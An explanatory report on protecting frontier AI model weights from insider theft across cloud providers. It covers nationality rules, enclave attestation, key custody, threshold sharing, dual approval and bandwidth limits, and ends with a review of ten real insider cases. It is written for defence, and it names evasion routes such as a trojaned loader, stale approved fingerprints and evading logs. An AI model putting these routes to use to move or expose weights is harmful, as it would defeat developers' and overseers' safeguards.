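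The rule against citizens of named countries is the hardest to justify. A company that accepts French engineers on work visas but rejects Chinese ones appears to discriminate by national origin, which federal law also forbids. The exception for government contracts in section 1324b covers only citizenship status, so even a government contract might not fully protect the employer.

DISA's citizenship rule at IL6 gives a cloud provider the legal basis it needs to turn away a green card holder. AWS goes beyond DISA's rule for IL4 and IL5 by staffing GovCloud only with citizens, presumably because of the terms of particular government contracts or on some other legal basis.

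Anthropic couldn't create the same exception by writing a citizens-only clause into its own contract with AWS, because the law refers to contracts with federal, state or local government. A developer could therefore have only citizens run the copies of its weights in a government region, but probably not the copies in commercial regions.

The law is less clear about existing employees. Section 1324b covers hiring, recruitment and firing, and doesn't mention which files an employee may open, so a developer might be able to hire without regard to citizenship and then keep non-citizens away from the weights. This would still be risky, because Clifford Chance got into trouble over who could work on one project, and other discrimination laws cover job conditions as well as hiring. It would be safer to give fewer people access to the weights, choose them by role, and vet them all in the same way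 regardless of citizenship.

The Pentagon could change this position through the AI security framework that Section 1513 requires it to write. If the framework included a nationality rule, the developer could cite it as a legal requirement, at least for the systems it covered. Until then, the developer generally can't require citizenship for access to the original weights, even though the government can require it for access to the copies in its most sensitive cloud regions.

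## Technical barriers and shared control of the weights

Technical barriers apply to every engineer in the same way. Someone who can't log in to a machine can't copy files from it, regardless of their nationality or what a foreign intelligence service has offered them. A developer can therefore use these barriers on its own research staff without the legal risk of restricting access by nationality. However, the people who build, update and repair the barriers keep some of the access that everyone else has lost.

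### Servers without a login

On an ordinary server, an administrator can log in, read the memory and copy any file. AWS designed its Nitro System, the platform under its modern rented machines, without this kind of access. Separate hardware cards handle storage and networking, and a security chip guards against tampering with the firmware. The hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine between customers, has no command line.

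AWS engineers maintain these machines through a limited set of administrative commands. According to AWS, the system authorises and logs every command, and none of them gives even the most privileged operator access to customer data. This makes repairs harder, because when engineers can't diagnose a rare fault from outside, they have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware. Microsoft instead kept live access to its systems and had escorts observe it.

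How well Nitro protects model weights depends on who is using the machine. If Anthropic rents it for training, the weights are customer data, and Nitro keeps AWS staff away from them. On Bedrock, the "customer" is effectively the AWS team that runs Bedrock. Nitro alone would keep out the people who operate the physical hosts, but not that team.

AWS addresses this risk with Mantle, its serving engine without login tools. Mantle now runs every Bedrock model, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. The parts of Mantle that handle weights also use attestation, a hardware-based cryptographic proof of which software a machine is running. A thief on the Bedrock team would have to get harmful code approved and signed, or change something outside the serving machines, such as the access rules for stored weights.

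Wilson (2026) points out in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that AWS has also put its restrictions on operator access into its service terms. A developer could sue if AWS broke those restrictions, but damages wouldn't recover a stolen copy of the weights.

### What NCC Group reviewed

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British cybersecurity consultancy, to review Nitro's design. *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the German edition of the report, assesses seven claims. Four are that AWS employees can't log in to a host, reach customer content through administrative commands, read encrypted storage, or read encrypted network traffic. The other three are that every administrative command requires authorisation, that every such command is logged, and that hosts run only tested and signed software.

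The reviewers judged that the design fully supported all seven claims. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori quotes their English summary that they "found no gaps" in the design that would undermine the claims. Operators use access tokens that expire quickly and cover only particular machines, and quotas limit how many machines one person can affect. The reviewers likened the harm a malicious operator could cause to that of a minor hardware failure.

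Redford and Kuan based these conclusions on interviews with senior Nitro engineers and on documents that AWS supplied. They did no hands-on testing and didn't check whether AWS had built the system as designed. They also left out the hypervisor, the Nitro cards, physical security and the general control plane, meaning the administrative services that start, copy and reconfigure machines.

The review is good evidence that AWS didn't design in a back door for its administrators, but much weaker evidence that a determined engineer couldn't get in through a software flaw, the control plane or the machine itself. It dates from early 2023, before Mantle.

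The reviewers noted that AWS has no business reason to let employees see customer data, and that its incentives therefore support the design. This is true of the company, but the argument is weaker for weights than for ordinary data because an intelligence service could offer an individual engineer a fortune for a frontier model.

AWS has since strengthened the hypervisor with a new component that controls all access to the memory of customers' virtual machines, as Saidi describes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. AWS used formal verification (mathematical proof) to show that one virtual machine can't read or change another's private data. According to Wilson, the machine-checked proof is 330,000 lines long.

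The proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assumes the hardware and compiler work correctly. AWS launched the component in 2026 on machines with its general-purpose Graviton5 processor, so it may not yet protect the servers that run frontier models. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs, which would let them check much more than NCC Group could.

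### Asking the customer first

Microsoft and Google still let staff reach customer data in some circumstances, but a customer can insist on approving each request. Microsoft's version is Customer Lockbox, which Microsoft offers for Azure's OpenAI service among many others. A request goes like this:

1. A support engineer fails to solve a problem with standard tools and asks for temporary extra permissions.
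2. An automated service checks the scope of the request and how the engineer signed in. It may also require approval from a manager at Microsoft.
3. If the work requires direct access to customer data, the customer's designated approvers get an email.
4. They approve or deny the request. If they do nothing for four days, it expires and the engineer gets no access.
5. If they approve, access lasts only for the period stated in the request.

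Treating silence as refusal is a good design because a busy administrator can't grant access by failing to respond. But Microsoft doesn't ask for approval in an emergency, when an engineer comes across customer data by accident, or when a government makes a legal demand. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, still listed all three exceptions in April.

Google's equivalent is Access Approval. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, the system signs each approval cryptographically, and a customer can revoke an active approval at any time. During a time-sensitive outage, however, Google may automatically approve its own request and record that it did so. Even then, engineers can't bypass the list of people allowed to reach the resource (Google Cloud, 2025).

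A customer can keep the encryption keys outside Google and use Key Access Justifications. Every key request from Google's systems must then include a reason, and the customer can refuse the request. This is stronger than an approval screen because Google's staff can't decrypt the stored data without the key, even in an emergency.

Emergency access is hard to avoid in a service that hospitals and armies depend on. A patient insider would wait for an outage to use it, because work is then urgent, reviewers are tired and access needs fewer approvals. Investigators can check the logs afterwards to see who did what, but that is too late to prevent the theft of weights.

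The bigger limitation is that these products, like the staffing rules, protect only the customer's own data. If an agency uses GPT-5.6 on Azure, an engineer's request to work on the stored weights would presumably never go to the agency for approval. OpenAI could approve requests only for files that it kept in Azure as a customer itself.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Multi-party custody applies the idea behind external keys to the weights themselves. It is any arrangement in which no single person or organisation can decrypt or move the weights alone. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by Anthropic with a security company, sets out a design for serving a model this way on somebody else's machines:

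1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in the cloud provider's storage. A key service, run by the developer or an outside organisation, holds the key.
2. The provider starts a serving machine with a protected area of memory, known as a trusted execution environment or enclave. Other programs on the machine can't read this memory, and neither can its operating system.
3. A small program called a loader starts inside the enclave. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the loader and signs a statement containing it. The statement also includes a temporary public key, which anyone can use to lock a message that only the enclave can open.
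4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software.
5. If they match, it locks the decryption key with the enclave's temporary public key and sends it over.
6. The enclave opens the decryption key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering prompts.

The provider's other software carries all these messages and could copy them, but the copies would contain only an encrypted file and an encrypted key. The encrypted file is still worth guarding, because a thief can store it and wait for someone to leak the key or break the encryption.

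Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until a machine needs to load the weights. This would suit a model that a few agencies use on fixed machines, but would be awkward for a commercial service that starts new machines all day.

The design protects only the copy in the cloud, not an unencrypted original on the developer's own storage. The developer could destroy that original once the encrypted copies are ready, or train the model inside protected memory from the start so that its researchers never have direct access to the weights. Either option would inconvenience researchers, who often want to examine or modify a model after training it.

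### The people behind the trusted software

Attestation proves which software is running but can't prove that the software is harmless. If an engineer hides a few lines of code in the loader to send out the decrypted weights, and that version is on the key service's approved list, the hardware will still confirm that the approved loader is running. The most powerful insiders are therefore the people who write, build and sign the loader and those who maintain the list.

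Pattern Labs and Anthropic want both the developer and the provider to be able to read the loader's source code. Whoever compiles that code could still add something to the program, so their best solution is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code separately and checks that the results are identical. An insider would then have to fool reviewers at both companies, each of which has its own reasons to look carefully.

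Old loader versions cause a subtler problem, so keeping the list of approved fingerprints up to date is as important as the encryption, though tedious. If engineers replace a flawed loader but nobody removes its fingerprint from the list, an insider could start the old version, exploit the flaw and receive the key as before.

Google uses a related control across its own infrastructure. Google Cloud says its systems check that someone has reviewed and approved production software before it runs, so that an employee acting alone is less able to reach user data by deploying a program. AWS requires signed updates on Mantle. Neither company has published enough to show how many people an insider would need to deceive.

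### Who holds the key

The key service decides which machines can open the weights, so whoever controls it has more power over a copy than almost any engineer on the serving team. There are several candidates:

| Key holder | What this protects | Who could still misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, in its own account at the provider | Weights against ordinary provider staff | The developer's account administrators; the provider itself |
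| Developer, on its own machines | Weights against the provider acting alone | The developer's key administrators |
| Cloud provider | Weights against thieves who get only the encrypted file | The provider's key and storage engineers |
| Government customer | The agency's control over when its copy runs | The agency's administrators |
| Outside key service | Weights against the developer's or provider's cloud staff acting alone | The service's administrators |

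Keeping the key in an account at the provider is most convenient, because the cloud's own key service can already check attestations. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone who takes over the developer's AWS administrator account could find the encrypted weights, add themselves to the key's access policy and decrypt the file. They also accept that the provider "essentially has access" to a key service it runs.

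If the developer runs the key service on its own machines, the provider can't edit the policy. But the developer then has to build a secure key service and keep a reliable connection to it, and mistakes in either could create a worse risk than the one it was trying to avoid. Another option is to run the key service inside an enclave, so that no person handles the key. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, though some current enclaves have no permanent storage for a key.

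Bedrock, as AWS and Poolside describe it, is closest to the arrangement in which the provider controls decryption. Attestation makes it harder for AWS staff to misuse that control, but AWS also runs the system that checks the attestation. A developer with a copy of its weights on Bedrock has good reasons to trust AWS, but it can't prevent decryption by withholding a key.

A developer can't easily hold the key to a copy of the weights in a classified region, where the machines have no connection to the public internet. The key service has to be inside the region, and cleared people have to run it. Anthropic could post a few cleared employees there. Otherwise the provider or the agency will control the key. The same applies to a model on an air-gapped system in a customer's own building.

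DISA's guide calls for Pentagon customers to control the keys to their own data, but it leaves open who should control the keys to a developer's weights. The Pentagon and the developer are likely to disagree about this. A developer that held the key and lost confidence in the provider could protect the weights by stopping the model from loading after the next restart. It could also switch off a military system in the middle of a contract dispute, and the Pentagon has already had a contract dispute with Anthropic. If an agency held the key, it could keep the model running even if the developer objected.

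Each copy of the weights should have its own key, no matter who holds it. If Anthropic used the same key in GovCloud, a Secret region and a commercial region, a leak of that key from any one region would unlock all three copies.

### Dividing a key into shares

Threshold sharing lets several parties hold a key together. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point.

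Suppose the secret key is 7. Choose a random slope, say 5, and define

f(x) = 7 + 5x modulo 11

where "modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The secret is the value at x = 0. Each party gets a different point on the line:

| Party | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 7 + 5 = 12, remainder 1 | (1, 1) |
| Cloud provider | 7 + 10 = 17, remainder 6 | (2, 6) |
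| Government customer | 7 + 15 = 22, remainder 0 | (3, 0) |

Any two parties can recover the key, which is the value at x = 0. Between the developer's share at x = 1 and the provider's at x = 2, the value rises from 1 to 6, so the slope is 5 and the key is 1 − 5 = −4, or 7 modulo 11. Between the provider's share and the customer's at x = 3, the value changes from 6 to 0, so the slope is −6, or 5 modulo 11, and the key is 6 − (2 × 5) = −4, which is again 7 modulo 11.

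A single party learns nothing about the secret. The developer knows only that the line passes through (1, 1). If the secret were 0, the slope would be 1; if the secret were 4, the slope would be 8. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, so they all remain equally likely. The method is the same for a real key, which has far too many possible values for anyone to guess. To require three parties instead of two, the key's creator uses a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine.

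The threshold determines which parties can act without the others. If two of the three shares are enough, the service survives when one party loses its share, but the provider and the government could start the model against the developer's wishes. If all three shares are necessary, any party can stop the model from loading, including by accident. The mathematics can enforce either threshold, so the parties have to agree on which to use.

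With threshold sharing, whoever creates the key knows all of it before dividing it, and a machine that combines the shares has the whole key again. Both steps should happen inside an attested enclave. In other methods, each party uses its share to do part of the decryption, so the full key never exists in one place. None of this protects the weights once they are decrypted in a serving machine's memory.

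### Two approvals for one command

NIST's dual authorization control, AC-3(2), requires two approvals for privileged commands or other actions that the organisation specifies. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and thinking in advance about emergencies in which a delay could endanger people.

NIST leaves two-person approval out of its standard baselines, even the one for high-impact systems, so a FedRAMP High authorisation doesn't show that a provider uses it. Google says that its staff can't access customer data without another person's approval, and AWS requires more than one approval for sensitive operations.

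For model weights, the list should cover reading or copying the file, changing access permissions, signing a new loader, adding a fingerprint to the approved list and turning off the logs.

Dual authorization is weaker than threshold sharing in one respect, because an administrator with enough authority over the system that enforces it can remove the requirement. With threshold sharing, no administrator can work out the key from one share. But dual authorization is far more flexible, since it can also cover actions that have no key to divide, such as changing a storage permission or updating software.

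The second approver also has to be able to refuse. Suppose two engineers on the storage team report to the same manager, who is under pressure from a foreign intelligence service. The manager tells one to prepare an urgent change and the other to approve it. If both comply, the log will record two independent approvals even though one person made the decision. A manager who decides who gets approval rights could do the same thing more slowly by appointing someone compliant.

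Choosing approvers from different teams or companies makes collusion harder. The developer could provide one of the two approvers for its own weights, which would also give it a say that it currently lacks on Bedrock. The approver should see the actual command, not just a description, because Microsoft's escorts showed that a witness who doesn't understand the work adds little. How much the second approver lowers the risk then depends on how likely the two are to collude.

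Dual authorization also protects employees, provided that outsiders know about it. An engineer who is being blackmailed can truthfully say that they can't copy the weights alone.

### Slowing the way out

The size of the weights allows a much cruder barrier. If a provider physically limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, even a thief who has defeated every other control has to wait. The time is the number of bits in the file divided by the speed of the link. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits:

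| Outbound limit | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days |

A thief could take a terabyte of weights during a night shift at 1 Gbit/s, but would need three months at 1 Mbit/s, which gives security staff more time to notice. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the model worse and shortens the transfer, but it would still take 23 days at the slower rate.

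The limit can be this low because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. One megabit per second can carry roughly 30,000 tokens of plain text every second. The weights can still be loaded at full speed, since the limit applies only to outgoing data.

A popular service needs far more capacity than that, so it has to run many groups of machines, each with its own limit. A thief who controls all the groups could get around these limits by taking a different part of the file from each. If a hundred groups hold the same model and each can send 1 Mbit/s, taking a hundredth of the file from each would take 22 hours. Security staff therefore have to monitor the total sent across all groups as well as the traffic on each link.

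Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, when it adopted stricter protections for its most capable models. The controls restrict outbound bandwidth from the secure environments where weights are stored. Anthropic said its systems could block traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. It called the controls preliminary and expected to tighten the limits over time. The announcement gave no figure, so outsiders can't tell whether a theft would take hours or months.

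*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for resisting attacks by the most capable states, would require a physical bandwidth limit around the isolated systems that hold weights. Larger transfers would have to use encrypted drives. That makes sense for rare, planned transfers, but it moves some of the risk from the network to the people who carry the drives.

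Partner clouds make it harder to stop insiders from stealing weights because a developer has to send terabytes to each cloud whenever it releases a model. This requires a fast route out for legitimate copies, which an insider will try to use. The developer can keep the route closed between releases and require two people to open it. Sending only encrypted files would also help, as long as the insider doesn't have the key.

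### AI chips and physical access

Confidential computing, which runs programs in attested, protected memory, started on ordinary processors. Frontier models run on AI accelerators such as NVIDIA's GPUs, so the protection has to extend to those chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways of doing this. Some accelerators, beginning with NVIDIA's H100, can decrypt data inside the chip, attest their own state and switch off debugging tools while they work. If an accelerator lacks this support, a provider can attach it to a protected area on the main processor, but the weights then travel unencrypted between the two. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this second method isn't completely secure.

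Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the company that operates the machines shouldn't be able to read the weights, the keys or the decrypted memory when a customer uses NVIDIA's protections. The operator can still turn the machines off, so a developer depends on it to keep the service running. NVIDIA doesn't claim that the protections stop a corrupt administrator of the key service, a physical attack, or side channels, which leak information through clues such as timing.

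Thiergart and colleagues found further gaps in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Blackwell relies on a protected area in the main processor to isolate its memory and verify its code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights on the accelerator. Current accelerators also can't prevent an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the dependence on the main processor. But new hardware protections take years to develop, and developers who want them have to persuade chip makers well before a design is final.

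The largest models add another difficulty because they run across many accelerators that constantly exchange data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of these connections out of their design, but the draft standard would require encrypting them.

Physical access remains the hardest problem. The weights must be decrypted while the chips compute with them, so a skilled attacker with enough time beside an open server may be able to read memory or signals that no remote administrator could reach. People disagree about how realistic this attack is in a well-run data centre, but nobody has shown that today's accelerators would withstand it.

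The draft standard calls for tamper protection around the chips' cores and memory. Until accelerators have this protection, a provider has to guard them against its own technicians with older measures, such as locking the racks, vetting and escorting the people who open them, and wiping a server's memory before anyone repairs it.

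## What known insider cases show

Ten cases of theft, leaking or sabotage by insiders show how well access controls work against people who already have a badge and a login. Six involve technology companies and four involve government work. Courts have convicted some of these people, while others face only charges or a lawsuit and may be innocent.

The ten cases are well documented, but they are not a random sample. American prosecutors and journalists take a special interest in cases involving foreign governments, so foreign links are probably more common in these ten than in insider theft generally.

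### Nineteen months at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. He wrote software that helped AI chips run efficiently in Google's data centres, and the job gave him legitimate access to confidential files about the hardware and the software that manages it.

Google already had many of the controls a careful company would want, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024). It limited the most sensitive files to staff whose work required them and logged transfers to outside storage. A system alerted security staff if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while the employee logged in from another. Google also automatically restricted network access for employees travelling to China.

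Ding evaded Google's logging by copying material from its files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. He began in May 2022. The first indictment covered more than 500 files, and a later one, according to the US Department of Justice, covered more than 1,000. Around June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. He later founded his own company in Shanghai and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

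Google's monitoring caught Ding once, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. A Google investigator questioned him within six days. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files, and Google didn't find them.

That interview was Google's best chance to limit the damage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

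Google discovered Ding's older uploads on about 29 December, more than 19 months after the first one. It reviewed his network history only because it had learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reported that investigators also found footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge, which made him appear to be at his American office while he was in China.

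A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the government the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

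Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A background investigation in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because the thefts began three years later. Continuous vetting might not have helped either, since a job offer from a start-up in China doesn't appear in American credit or arrest records. A block on uploads to personal accounts would have been more useful, or at least a full search of his history after the first alert.

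### Copying files before leaving

xAI, the developer of Grok, accuses a former engineer of a much quicker theft. Xuechen Li is a Chinese citizen who says he is a permanent resident of Canada, according to xAI's *Complaint* (2025). He joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 engineers and had access to components across the company's whole technology stack. xAI says it checked the backgrounds of staff who could reach its data and used NIST's SP 800-171 as its security baseline. NIST wrote that standard for contractors that hold sensitive government information.

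xAI alleges that Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025. He resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI, and certified on his last day, 1 August, that he had returned everything. xAI discovered the copying on 11 August during a routine review of logs from software designed to detect and prevent such transfers. The software evidently recorded the transfer but did not stop it.

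According to xAI, Li had renamed and compressed the files and deleted his system logs, and he admitted this in writing with his lawyer present. heise online's *AI secrets* reported that the lawsuit against him and an FBI investigation were still open in June 2026. xAI also sued OpenAI, but Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported that a judge dismissed that case for good the same month.

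On the day of the alleged copying, Li received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. Investigators often look for debts, so a financial check would have made him look safe.

Weibao Wang joined a confidential Apple project in March 2016, according to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment*. He attended secrecy training about two weeks later and took a yearly course that covered the handling of confidential material. Prosecutors charged him in 2023 with stealing self-driving car technology, and allege that he had accepted a job with a Chinese company's American subsidiary months before he told Apple he was leaving. Apple noticed his unusual access when it reviewed its logs after he left in 2018. He flew to China the night agents searched his home.

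Chenguang Gong, a citizen of both the United States and China, took more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area. The US Department of Justice says they included technology developed for the US government to detect nuclear missile launches and track hypersonic missiles. He pleaded guilty and received 46 months in prison. Gong worked at the company for only a few months in 2023 and had applied to Chinese government talent programmes for years before that. He would have met a citizens-only rule, but an investigator who asked about foreign ties might have found the applications.

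Rules for cutting off departing staff take effect too late to prevent some of these thefts. FedRAMP's old rule at the High level allowed one hour to cut off access after someone left, but Li had allegedly copied the files a week before his last day. A company can't identify everyone who is secretly job hunting, so it has to restrict large transfers all the time.

Ding and Li both signed statements that they had kept nothing, and their employers had no good way to check.

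### Two cases with Saudi links

The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* describes a plot to give Saudi officials private information about Twitter users. The employees were Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen who helped keep the site running, and Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen who managed media partnerships in the Middle East. Prosecutors said Alzabarah looked up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, although neither man's job required access to users' private data.

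Twitter suspended Alzabarah late that year after Western intelligence officials warned it about him, the *New York Times* later reported. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. Even without knowing either man's loyalties, Twitter could have prevented much of this by limiting private data to staff who needed it and requiring a reason for each lookup.

The OpenAI case is still open. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device in a restricted conference room, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The room had no camera at the time, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who was not authorized to enter the room, nearby about six times that month. OpenAI installed a camera,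 which recorded him going in and checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025. He pleaded not guilty in November to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

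Prosecutors have pointed to the engineer's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also said a Saudi military official paid for his wife's flight out of the country after his arrest. His lawyers say the official is a relative by marriage.

There is little evidence of a foreign plot so far. Alfozan's lawyer wrote in a motion for his release that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was over. A judge first held Alfozan without bail and then ordered his release on a $1 million bond, as AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in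 OpenAI Case* (2026) reported.

The case is a useful test of nationality rules, whatever the court decides. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that Alfozan had been a permanent resident since 2020 and was due for a citizenship interview in November. He was therefore a U.S. person and met the nationality rule for IL4 and IL5. GovCloud's citizens-only rule would have excluded him in September but might have admitted him within months. A Tier 3 investigation would at least have included questions about foreign contacts.

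A recorder could pick up executives discussing where the weights are, who can approve a transfer or which employee is unhappy. Those details would help a thief plan a larger operation, even though the recorder can't capture terabytes of weights.

### Administrators who turned on their employers

Nickolas Sharp had the kind of access that matters most for weights in a cloud. He led the cloud team at Ubiquiti, which makes networking equipment, and held administrator credentials for its AWS account and source code repositories. In December 2020 he used those credentials to download gigabytes of confidential data. He connected through a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, and set some logs to be kept for only one day.

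Colleagues noticed the intrusion a few weeks later, and Ubiquiti put Sharp on the team investigating it. He then sent the company an anonymous demand for about $2 million. During the copying, his home internet connection had briefly failed and come back without the VPN, so the logs recorded his home IP address. Without that failure, he might have escaped detection. Sharp pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

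If Ubiquiti had required two people to approve bulk copying and changes to the logs, Sharp would have needed an accomplice. It should also have kept a copy of the logs that he couldn't change. Both measures apply to stored weights, because the administrator of an AWS storage account could copy a much more valuable file and change the logs as Sharp did.

The brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for Opexus, a company that hosts data for US government agencies. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to crimes that included hacking into State Department systems. Opexus hired them after a background check that covered only the previous seven years, then fired them in February 2025 after learning about their past.

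Opexus fired two brothers in a meeting, and prosecutors allege that one of them still had access afterward and deleted about 96 government databases within roughly an hour. Even FedRAMP's one-hour limit for disabling access might have been too slow. Disabling both brothers' accounts before the meeting would have been safer.

The Akhters are the best example here of what vetting can do, because a criminal record check that went back further would have found their convictions. Requiring a second person to approve database deletions would also have helped. For weights, deletion is a smaller danger than theft because the developer has other copies, but an administrator who can delete a model can often also change who has access to it.

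### Trusted with secrets

Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that builds hacking tools for the US government and its allies. An Australian citizen, he had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency. Between 2022 and 2025 he sold at least eight components of these tools to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. He pleaded guilty in October 2025.

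Williams had unusually broad access to Trenchant's secure networks and carried the files out on a portable drive. When the company learned that one of its tools had leaked, it put him in charge of the investigation, much as Ubiquiti had done with Sharp. Requiring a second approver might not have stopped him if the approver was his subordinate. A guard checking for drives at the exit might have been more likely to stop him, if the guard was willing to search someone so senior.

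This case is probably the closest of the ten to a theft of weights. Williams took software from a network designed to keep outsiders out. The buyer could use it immediately, and Williams's employer could not recall it. Prosecutors put the loss at $35 million, although the broker paid him only about $1.3 million.

Jack Teixeira held a Top Secret clearance and maintained computer networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022 he shared classified information with an online chat group, first typing it out and later posting photographs of documents. He did it largely to impress his friends. He was an American citizen with no known foreign contacts of concern. In 2024 he was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

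Teixeira's supervisors caught him taking notes on intelligence he had no need to read and told him to stop, but the Air Force's inspector general found that some of them deliberately failed to report everything they knew. He kept his access until the documents he had leaked spread to other websites and journalists wrote about them in April 2023.

Teixeira's job was to maintain the systems, not to use the intelligence on them. A storage engineer in a Secret cloud region similarly needs to keep the weights file available but has no reason to open it. Encrypting the file with a key held by someone else would therefore protect the weights better than further background investigation of the engineer.

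### The cases side by side

The last three columns show whether each control would probably have stopped the person. "Deeper vetting" means a Tier 3 or Tier 5 investigation before the person got access.

| Case | What the insider took or did | How it came out | Time to discovery | Deeper vetting | Citizens-only rule | Second approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Chip and data centre files | Appearance in Beijing, then a log search | 19 months | Unlikely | Yes | Possibly |
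| Li, xAI (alleged) | AI trade secrets | Log review | 17 days | Unlikely | Yes | Possibly |
| Wang, Apple (charged) | Self-driving car files | Log review | Weeks | Unlikely | Unclear | Possibly |
| Gong, research company | Missile sensor files | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly | No | Possibly |
| Alzabarah and Abouammo, Twitter | Private user data | Warning from intelligence officials | Months | Unlikely | Only Alzabarah | Yes |
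| Alfozan, OpenAI (charged) | Hid a recording device | OpenAI found the device | About 2 days | Possibly | Yes, at the time | No |
| Sharp, Ubiquiti | Source code and cloud data | Colleagues, then a VPN failure | Weeks | Unlikely | Unclear | Yes |
| Williams, Trenchant | Hacking tools | A tool turned up outside | Over 2 years | Unlikely | Yes | Doubtful |
| Teixeira, Air National Guard | Classified documents | Documents spread online | Over a year | No | No | Unlikely |
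| Akhter brothers, Opexus (charged) | Deleted databases | The damage was obvious | Same day | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

These cases suggest that a clearance is a poor guarantee of trustworthiness. Teixeira had passed one of the government's most thorough background investigations, and Williams had worked for an allied intelligence agency. Vetting would most clearly have helped with the Akhters, whose convictions were public. For most of the others, the problems began after hiring or left no record an investigator would have checked.

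A citizens-only rule would have excluded Ding, Li, Alzabarah, Alfozan and Williams, but the companies would also have lost every other foreign employee. These cases also overrepresent foreigners, for the same reason that the espionage datasets do.

Looser nationality rules would have excluded fewer of these insiders. A U.S.-person rule would have admitted Alfozan. A rule against citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would have admitted Alfozan, Alzabarah and Williams, because Saudi Arabia and Australia aren't on the list. A location rule would have stopped very little, since most of them did the damage from inside the United States.

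A second approver helps most when the action is rare and has no routine purpose. Few people at Ubiquiti needed to copy every repository, and nobody at Opexus needed to delete 96 databases in an hour. Ding's case is harder, because he had to open confidential files to do his job. If Google had required approval for every file, his colleagues would soon have approved the requests without checking them. Google could have required approval only for uploads to personal accounts, which might have worked if its software had recognised a PDF made from copied notes.

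Requests to copy a model's full weights should also be rare enough for an approver to take seriously.

### Who noticed

Log reviews first exposed Li and Wang, and an alert caught a small part of Ding's copying, but in each case the files had already left. Google already had logs of Ding's first uploads in 2022, and they would have been just as incriminating then if anyone had looked.

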